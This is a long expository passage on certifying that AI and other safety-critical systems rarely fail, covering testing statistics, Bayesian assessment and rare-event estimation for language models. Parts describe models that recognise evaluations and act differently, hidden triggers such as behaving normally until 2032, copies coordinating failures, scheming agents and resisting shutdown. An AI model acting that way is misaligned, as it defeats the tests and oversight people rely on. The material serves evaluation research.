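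The benefit depends on how the system combines the outputs. If either of two programs can shut down a reactor, adding the second cannot increase the number of missed emergencies, but it can increase the number of false alarms. A majority vote can make a good system worse. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On average, voting was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best model on hard questions and 2 points less on easier ones, because weaker models outvoted the strongest. When the models were similarly accurate, three different models beat three answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

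A developer can also choose models that are likely to fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, predict shared mistakes from answers to unrelated open-ended questions. They compress two models' answers together and separately, and treat the answers as similar in structure if compressing them together saves a lot of space. They use scrambled copies of the answers to correct for length and for which characters appear. Among 38 models, pairs with less similar structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models selected this way gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority voting, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The method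 can help a developer choose a backup model, but the relationship is much too weak to support a limit on joint failures.

Diversity has a different effect in a fleet, where the copies are not backups for one another. Suppose a city has 1,000 identical taxis that all stop together on one day in 1,000. It replaces them with two fleets of 500 from different makers, each of which stops on one day in 1,000, independently of the other. The chance that all 1,000 taxis stop falls to one in a million, but the chance that at least 500 stop doubles to about 0.2%. Splitting the fleet reduces the expected damage only if losing 500 taxis is less than half as harmful as losing 1,000.

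### From shared inputs to shared shocks

When every copy receives the same inputs, an evaluator can certify a limit on the rate of joint failures by counting the whole group's result on each input as one example. As before, 299 random inputs without a joint failure support a limit of 1%, however correlated the copies' failures are. Ron and colleagues tested 48 programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 0.043% of the inputs, which supports a much tighter limit of 0.047%.

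This limit applies only to the kinds of input the test generated. Ron and colleagues point out that their experiment did not cover problems that arise while the programs are running, such as network outages or crashes of external tools. Such a problem can disable programs that have no coding mistakes in common.

The number of tests can also be misleading. Waymo's 7,000 crossings at dark signals all came from one blackout, so they provide only one example of a blackout on that scale. If each example is the whole fleet on one day, a year without a mass stoppage only puts the chance below 0.82% per day, which still allows three stoppages a year.

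Evaluators can learn more by staging the shock. After the blackout, the safety expert Philip Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills. A drill estimates the chance of mass failure given a particular shock, and other records show how often that shock occurs. For a list of shocks that includes ordinary days,

P(mass failure) ≤ Σ P(shock) · P(mass failure given that shock) + P(a shock not on the list)

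Suppose large blackouts happen on one day in 1,000. If 59 independent, realistic drills produce no mass failure, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a mass failure during a blackout is below 5%. Blackouts would then add at most one mass failure per 20,000 days on average. The drills would have to involve the full number of cars, or a simulation that reproduces the load on the remote workers, because a procedure that works for 50 cars may fail for 1,000.

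Drills cannot limit the last term. A large power cut belonged on the list because California often loses power, as the former safety regulator Missy Cummings said after the blackout. Other shocks may be new. The developer could cause one, because a software update that goes to every car at once, like the one Waymo announced after the blackout, can introduce the same fault in all of them. Copies of a model might even coordinate their failures deliberately and wait for a signal that no test contains.

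## How much testing would rule out a rare catastrophe?

The probability that one use of a system ends in catastrophe is a per-example average, so the only obstacle to certifying that it is low is the number of tests. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below p takes about 3/p independent uses without a catastrophe. For the worst outcomes, the acceptable p is tiny, so the number of uses needed is very large.

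The best-known target comes from civil aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Showing this by testing, at 95% confidence, takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night.

The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That implies about ten hours of flying a day for each aircraft. Flight control is only one of many critical systems on board.

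### Why the gap is hard to close

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

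Testing faster than real time can help more. A system that makes one decision a day, tested at ten decisions a second, would show its first failure after 1.3 years on average. Butler and Finelli dismissed this approach for flight control, which already handles ten or more inputs a second. The approach is more realistic for an AI system that does short tasks, since three billion tests at one cent each would cost $30 million.

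In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the test set-up, including whether the scorer recognises every failure. Suppose that one in a million situations in deployment is of a kind the simulator cannot produce. The system could fail in all of them, so even an unlimited number of simulated tests without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of one in a million, which is a thousand times the aviation target.

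Developers can also fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and the only way to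 gain confidence that it hasn't is another long run without failures.

Backup programs don't solve the problem either, because developers would have to show that joint failures are rare enough. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two or more would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the developers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

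A developer's good record is also weak evidence that its next system will meet its target. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an assessor with no prior opinion of it should give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system misses its target.

They apply similar reasoning to a system's own record. For an assessor with no prior opinion, the chance that a system with t failure-free hours behind it will run for another s hours without failing is

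t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. An assessor can be much more confident than this only if they already strongly believed the system was reliable before it ran.

### What 270 million driverless miles show

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover in 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about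 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that driverless cars cause no more injuries than human drivers would take less than 4 million miles without an injury.

Waymo's cars have now almost reached the first of these targets. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

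Waymo's record is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the reduction in injury crashes. Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 200 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 36, a reduction of 82%. At 95% confidence, the true reduction would be at least 76%. The main uncertainty is then Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, which depends on matching the roads and driving conditions and correcting for unreported injuries. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about a quarter of injuries go unreported.

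The record is too short to show the same for deaths. At the 2013 human rate, 270 million miles would lead to about 2.9 deaths on average. A record with no deaths would give an upper limit of 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. One death would raise the limit to 1.76, and two would raise it to 2.33. The human figure includes every death regardless of fault, so the count for driverless cars must too. The human rate is also a national average that includes fast rural roads. If people driving on Waymo's routes have a lower death rate, it would take even more miles to show that the cars match it. The large drop in injury crashes makes fewer deaths plausible, but fatal crashes may have different causes.

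These calculations also assume that one unchanging system drove all the miles, but developers keep updating the software. Suppose ten versions each drove 27 million miles without a death. If only the latest version's miles count, the upper limit is about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) give one possible reason to count the older miles. If a simple safety system that stops the car prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while the main driving software changes. But an update can change which mistakes the safety system has to catch, so they extend their method to cases where the assessor has partial beliefs about how the failure rates before and after a change are related. A move to a new city or country raises the same problem.

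### Using what was known before the test

The RAND calculation uses only the miles driven, but a company would normally have other reasons to think a car is safe before putting it on the road. *Bayesian inference* takes these into account. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. The result is a probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which an ordinary confidence level does not provide.

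Nobody can justify a complete prior, yet when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's details. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor therefore specifies only the beliefs they can defend, and reports the lowest confidence compatible with them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to RAND's example. Let p be the human death rate per mile and let ε be one hundredth of p.

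1. **State the partial beliefs.** Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car's death rate is at most ε. She is also certain that it is at least 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can always burst at high speed. She doesn't say how the probability is spread within these ranges.
2. **Find the worst prior that fits.** This is the prior under which miles without a death do least to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. It puts the whole 90% at ε, the highest rate that belief allows, and the other 10% just above p, where an unsafe car has the best chance of passing the test.
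3. **Update it.** After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is safe enough are (0.9 / 0.1) · exp(n(p − ε)).
4. **Find the number of miles.** A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The prior odds are already 9 to 1, so the test only has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1.

This gives

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million therefore depends on being 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. If that confidence is 10%, the same method requires 476 million miles. At 50% it requires 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and at 95% it requires none.

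Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simulations, or from checking a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning. An assessor could also look at how many similar systems, verified the same way, later turned out to have no dangerous faults. Such records are scarce, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a supposedly proven property of a program turned out to be false.

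The method cannot support a limit below ε, however many miles the car drives, because the assessor has stated no grounds for believing in a lower rate. It is also very sensitive to failures. One death raises the distance required by Zhao and colleagues' formula from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, but raises RAND's requirement only from 275 million to 435 million. The first increase is so large because, after a death, the worst prior puts the 90% probability at the lowest possible death rate, 10⁻¹⁵, where a death would be almost impossible even in a billion miles. That lowest rate makes no difference when there are no deaths.

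### When success lowers confidence

A car that drives into conditions it can't handle may make several mistakes in a row, so its failures are not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to such cases in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. In their model, the chance of failing a test can depend on whether the system failed the previous one, and the assessor states how much she doubts that the tests are independent. They find that failure-free testing will eventually lower her confidence in the system unless she is confident enough in it at the start.

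A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the assessor considers only three possibilities:

| Possibility | Before testing | After 1,000 clean tests | After 1 million | After 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails once in a million tests, independently | 90% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 38% |
| Fails once in 100 tests, independently | 9% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Always fails in 1% of conditions, and all the tests share the same conditions | 1% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 62% |

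The first thousand tests raise her confidence in the safe system because they nearly rule out the second possibility. But even a system that fails only once in a million tests has just a 0.7% chance of passing five million. If all the tests share the same conditions, a perfect record is 99% likely, however many tests she runs. So the long run of successes becomes evidence that the tests were too alike to reveal the problem.

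A real system may fail much less often than one time in a million, which would also explain the record. The worst prior assigns no probability to this unless the assessor can justify some belief in it. If part of her initial 90% were confidence that the system has no faults, the decline would stop, because a faultless system passes every test.

Salako and Zhao also find that a few failures can give more confidence than none. In the example, five isolated failures in five million tests would rule out the third possibility and fit the first one well. However, they find that assuming independence still leads to conservative conclusions in some cases.

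Records that omit details about failures can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned action in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026). The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a coarse record gives only the total number of failures. They show that such a record can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor uses conservative methods.

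Suppose the assessor believes that the monitor makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, nearly always a needless intervention. A total of four failures in 50,000 decisions fits this belief well. But if two of the four were missed dangers, they are strong evidence against the belief, and the total doesn't show that. It can be difficult to tell which kind of failure occurred. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary, so the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

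### Tests that a model recognises

An AI model may notice that it is being tested, and then even varied and carefully recorded tests may not represent deployment. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for unintended goals or behaviour, in 96% of cases.

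The model may have considered that it was being tested without behaving differently because of it, and if so, the test results still apply to deployment. To check, an evaluator could look only at the 4% of cases in which the model didn't mention that it might be in a test. Out of 3,000 tests without a failure, this would leave about 120, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%. Even this limit would be doubtful, because those 120 cases are not a random sample of deployment and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

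A model that does harm only when it classifies a situation as real with high confidence could pass any number of tests that it identifies as tests. This resembles the third possibility in the table, because the tests all share the condition that they look like tests. More realistic tests reduce the problem, but for a limit of one in a billion, even a tiny remaining difference between the tests and real use matters. Observing the model in real use avoids this problem, but then any failure does real harm.

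### What laws and safety cases ask for

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines catastrophic risk by the size and type of harm. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

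- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition doesn't include a number for how improbable such an incident has to be. Levy and Perl found the same gap in the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Without a number, nobody can calculate how much testing is enough. If a regulator set the limit at one incident in 1,000 years of deployment, a developer would need about 3,000 years of deployment without an incident, with the model and its use unchanged.

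Some engineering requirements include a number, and a *safety case* for AI can too. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) presents a trial safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use an AI agent to write the robots' software. The safety case is meant to show that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products built with the agent.

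The case uses the union bound to split its overall target into limits of 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice and 1 in 20,000 for all other harm. It splits the second limit into 1 in 40,000 each for mistakes and scheming, where scheming means that the agent secretly pursues its own goals. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived the overall target.

The table shows how much failure-free evidence it would take to support various targets by testing alone, at 95% confidence.

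| Target | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Flight control: 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours |
| Processor for urban trains: 10⁻¹² per hour | 3 trillion hours |
| Protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant: 10⁻⁷ per demand | 30 million demands |
| Protection system of a later UK reactor design: 10⁻⁹ per demand | 3 billion demands |
| Driverless cars: the 2013 human death rate | 275 million miles |
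| RobotCorp, harm without malice: 1 in 20,000 per three months | 60,000 three-month deployments |

For RobotCorp, this would amount to 15,000 years of deployment, plus the time it takes for the finished robots to reveal any harm.

Aviation regulators rely largely on rules for how developers write and check aircraft software. Levy and Perl defend this approach, noting that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the main standard. Littlewood and Strigini object that following good practice doesn't establish a particular failure rate. If nobody can show that a system meets its target, they would prefer society to decide openly whether to accept a less demanding target, at least when the system is new. They also argue that the limit on what testing can show varies with the system and the evidence available.

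The RobotCorp safety case relies mainly on controls around the agent, including physical limits that software cannot override and several checks on its code. Evaluators can test these checks by planting harmful changes and counting how many get through. The results don't depend on whether the agent behaves well when it suspects an evaluation. Barrett and colleagues list that possibility as a serious unresolved objection to the case's claim that the agent lacks the ability to scheme.

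These tests could still require a lot of data. If the agent attempts sabotage once and the checks have to limit the risk to 1 in 40,000, evaluators need about 120,000 planted changes with no misses. Two independent layers of checks that each miss at most 1 in 200 changes would achieve the same limit with about 600 tests per layer. But the safety case depends on the checks sharing no weaknesses, which Barrett and colleagues list as another unresolved problem. They could not make a convincing case for the deployment RobotCorp originally wanted, so they considered instead whether the company should pay for more controls and evidence.

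## Can a catastrophe's probability be estimated before one is seen?

The rule of three uses very little of the information in a test. A harmless answer counts as one clean result, whether the model nearly gave a harmful answer or was unlikely to. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anyone who can see these probabilities can multiply those of an answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer, even if the model has never given it.

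The exact failure rate for a prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers. There are too many possible answers to compute that sum, so researchers estimate it. They can estimate rates much lower than plain sampling could detect, but a certificate would also need a bound on the estimate's error.

### Sampling from a less safe version

If a model's failure rate on a prompt is p, then n plain samples estimate it with a typical relative error of

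√((1 − p) / (np))

For p = 10⁻⁴ and an error of 10%, n is about a million. Roughly 100 of those answers will be harmful.

Importance sampling, which can estimate a new agent's risk from an old agent's logs, works better here because the evaluator can choose which version of the model to sample from. It draws from an altered version that gives harmful answers more often, and each harmful answer x gets a weight, called the *likelihood ratio*:

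w(x) = (probability of x from the original) / (probability of x from the altered version)

The average weight, with harmless answers counted as 0, is an unbiased estimate of p.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered version gives it half the time. The answer's weight is the ratio of these probabilities, 0.0002. If 50 of 100 answers from the altered version are harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100, or 1 in 10,000. Its typical error is 10%, which would take a million samples from the original to match. The reduction is smaller in practice because a real model can give many different harmful answers, with different weights. An ideal altered version would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal the original's total probability of a harmful answer, and one sample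 would be enough, but nobody knows how to sample from such a version directly.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much harm ordinary tests miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

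| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge labeled the harmful answers, and with so many answers, even rare false alarms could affect the results. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The result for Olmo suggests a much lower false-alarm rate, at most about 1 in 50,000 if the rate is the same for every request. The rate could be higher for models whose refusals contain more detail.

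Angell and colleagues then made altered versions of the models by changing their internal activations, and chose the version that gave the most precise estimates. Importance sampling matched the rates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It also worked for invented facts and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and reduced the number of samples needed more for sycophancy, which was rarer.

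These comparisons leave out requests with no harmful answers in 10,000 plain samples, so they only check the method down to a rate of about 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling gives only rough estimates near that limit. Ten harmful answers in 10,000, for example, are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. For some requests, the method produced estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

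### What the altered version leaves out

An estimate can be far too low if the altered version rarely fails in the same way as the original. Suppose the original gives harmful answer A once in a million samples and harmful answer B 99 times in a million, so p is 1 in 10,000. The altered version gives A half the time, but B only once in a billion samples. A test of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no B, so the estimate will be about one in a million, which is 100 times too low. If B appeared once, its weight of 99,000 would raise the estimate to about 99, which is impossible for a probability. The method is still unbiased, because the rare huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

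A certificate would need a limit on the weights. If W is the largest weight of any harmful answer, then

p ≤ W · (rate of harmful answers from the altered version)

For example, if W is 0.001 and the harmful rate is at most 50%, p is at most 0.05%. But W is a maximum over all harmful answers, so sampling can't establish it. Angell and colleagues mix the altered version with the original so that every answer the original can give remains possible. This rules out infinite weights, but it doesn't guarantee the weights below 1 that a useful limit requires.

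The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define the network. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend it to models that reason before answering and to conversations with several turns, but they tested neither extension. The estimates may be less precise for long conversations, just as they are for agents' long episodes.

A precise estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the risk from similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. They confirmed by plain sampling that the differences were real. With 100 answers per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of requests in their original wording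 and 61% in their worst paraphrase. To estimate the risk in deployment, an evaluator therefore needs to know how risk varies across prompts, including untested ones.

### Forecasting the riskiest of many prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be when a model receives many more prompts than its developer tested. Their *Gumbel-tail method* has four steps:

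1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S = 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

Converting back to probabilities gives

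−ln pₙ = C · n^(−k)

where pₙ is the forecast risk of the worst of n prompts, and C and k are positive constants from the fitted line. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies the logarithm of the risk by the same factor. Suppose that, among 1,000 test prompts, the riskiest 1% have a risk above 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest 0.1% have a risk above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is then 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%. For 100,000 prompts it is 2.1%, and for a million it is 5.4%.

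Using a straight line assumes a Gumbel tail, which is one of the three types that extreme value theory allows and the case ξ = 0 of the generalised Pareto distribution. Jones and colleagues made this assumption by analogy with the way language models improve with more training. If the true tail has a positive ξ, distant forecasts will be too low.

The method can forecast three measures of risk: the risk of the worst prompt, the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt gets one answer. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They also tested whether system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. In most tests, they based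 their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 prompts. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: risk of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
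| Misuse: at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: risk of the worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts for the worst misuse prompt were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000, to produce that error. The small errors for the worst prompt in the multiple-choice tests are less impressive because those probabilities were much larger and had less room to vary.

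The method underestimated the risk of the worst misuse prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An upper limit at 95% confidence should be too low only 5% of the time, so the forecasts would need a safety margin to meet that standard. The margin might have to be wide, because each forecast depends on only ten scores. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

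Most of the misuse tests also used a substitute for the real harm. Sampling thousands of answers to every prompt was too expensive, so Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled between 100 and 500 answers per prompt and checked whether each contained a keyword indicating useful instructions. With up to 10,000 deployment prompts, the average error for the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. When the worst prompt's risk rose from below 50% in testing to above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted the rise 75% of the time.

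Importance sampling can replace the substitute with an estimate of the actual risk. Angell and colleagues did this for their 7,725 paraphrased requests, using 30% of them to forecast the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They took F directly from the tested prompts instead of fitting a tail, and the forecasts closely matched the results. This test was easier than those of Jones and colleagues because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set. The random split also seems to have put paraphrases of the same request in both sets. Without a fitted tail, the method can't forecast a risk higher than the highest among the tested prompts. If the riskiest tested prompt has a risk of 20%, F(0.3) is 1, so the forecast chance of meeting a prompt with a risk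 above 30% is zero.

### Calculating the probability from the network

Both methods described so far use a model's answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's weights, without having to find an input that causes one.

A network with one neuron shows how the probability of an unseen event could be estimated. Suppose the neuron adds 3 times one input to 4 times another, and the inputs are independent and follow standard bell curves. The sum then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so it exceeds 30 in about one in a billion samples. This calculation needs no samples, whereas observing the event would take about a billion. In a larger network, the values stop following exact bell curves after the first layer, so the calculation is only approximate.

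*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) turned this question into a measurable problem called *low probability estimation*. The task was to estimate how often a language model, given random text, would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two or four layers on eight kinds of random text. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

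Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that search for inputs leading to the token. A third, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the model's internal activations from each run into two parts and combines each first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the model outputs the token only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual in one run in 10,000. Among 65,536 runs, about 6.6 will have an unusual first part and 6.6 an unusual second part, but probably none will have both. The artificial runs contain about 43 such combinations, which gives the correct estimate of 10⁻⁸ if the parts are independent. If the second part is ten times as likely to be unusual when the first one is, the true probability is 10⁻⁷, so the estimate is ten times too low, and the original runs would probably not reveal the error.

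Importance sampling gave better results, but Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that don't require finding an input that causes the rare output. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random. An input that triggers a dangerous model's bad behavior could be similarly hard to find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

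Wu and Hilton propose testing for such behaviour with a very broad distribution of inputs, which gives some probability to anything the model might encounter in deployment. If every input is at least a millionth as likely under the broad distribution as in deployment, the failure rate in deployment is at most a million times the rate under the broad distribution. Showing that the deployment rate is below 10⁻⁶ would then require showing that the rate under the broad distribution is below 10⁻¹², which is far too low to estimate by sampling. The definition of catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident when given nonsense.

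The methods' ranking depends on how they are scored. Importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero, which Wu and Hilton's measure of error can't handle. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities of other tokens. Someone estimating the probability of a real catastrophe would not have such probabilities. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison with a measure that allows estimates of zero and needs no adjustment. By that measure, methods based on activations performed better than importance sampling.

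Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many sets of activations and keeps those closest to producing the token. It then copies these, changes the copies slightly at random, and repeats the process until the activations produce the token. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the estimated probability. If the method keeps one in ten at each of nine stages, for example, the estimate is one in a billion.

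Parulekar and Liu's estimates were less biased than those from quadratic logit decomposition, which tended to be too high, but varied more from token to token. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily. The new method assumes a distribution for the activations, and some of the extreme activations it explores may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are diagnostic evidence, not safety certificates. They also used the same small models as Wu and Hilton, so nobody knows whether the results hold for modern ones.

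### How far estimation from weights has come

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes the most precise results so far. It studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of neural network, with random weights and no training. The method tracks the approximate distribution of values through the network, layer by layer, starting with bell curves and adding corrections. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It sometimes estimated an event's probability to within 30% when the event was 100 times too rare for sampling with similar computation. The method works less well for deeper networks, and its code often takes longer to run than sampling despite doing fewer calculations.

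The method does not yet work for trained networks. Training creates structure that the bell-curve approximation and its simplest corrections can miss, and the dangerous behaviour of a real model would be part of that structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account, describes a plan to record this structure as it forms during training and pass it to the estimation algorithm. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. According to the post, ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such structure. The plan also lacks a way to handle the prompts that real users send and a mathematical definition of good behaviour.

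Watching the training may be necessary because a program can probably be disguised so well that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. A finished model's weights could in principle hide a dangerous behaviour this way. The record of the training might be no easier for people to understand. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation of a network could be as large as the network itself and make no sense to a human, as long as an algorithm can use it.

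Even a working method of this kind would produce estimates without a guaranteed margin of error. ARC's calculations treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to, so an unknown link between them can make an estimate badly wrong. An assessor could still use the estimate to support a prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference if similar estimates had proved accurate for comparable models.

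### Failures the data give no hint of

A forecast can be far too low if a cause of failure doesn't appear in the test. In the earlier example with 1,000 test prompts, the fitted line implies that only about one prompt in 100 billion has a risk above 50%. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a trigger that always makes the model fail. There is a 99.9% chance that the test doesn't include the trigger, in which case the line stays the same and the forecast is 100,000 times too low. The largest forecasts that Jones and colleagues checked covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. They suggest extending the line to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked whether it holds that far.

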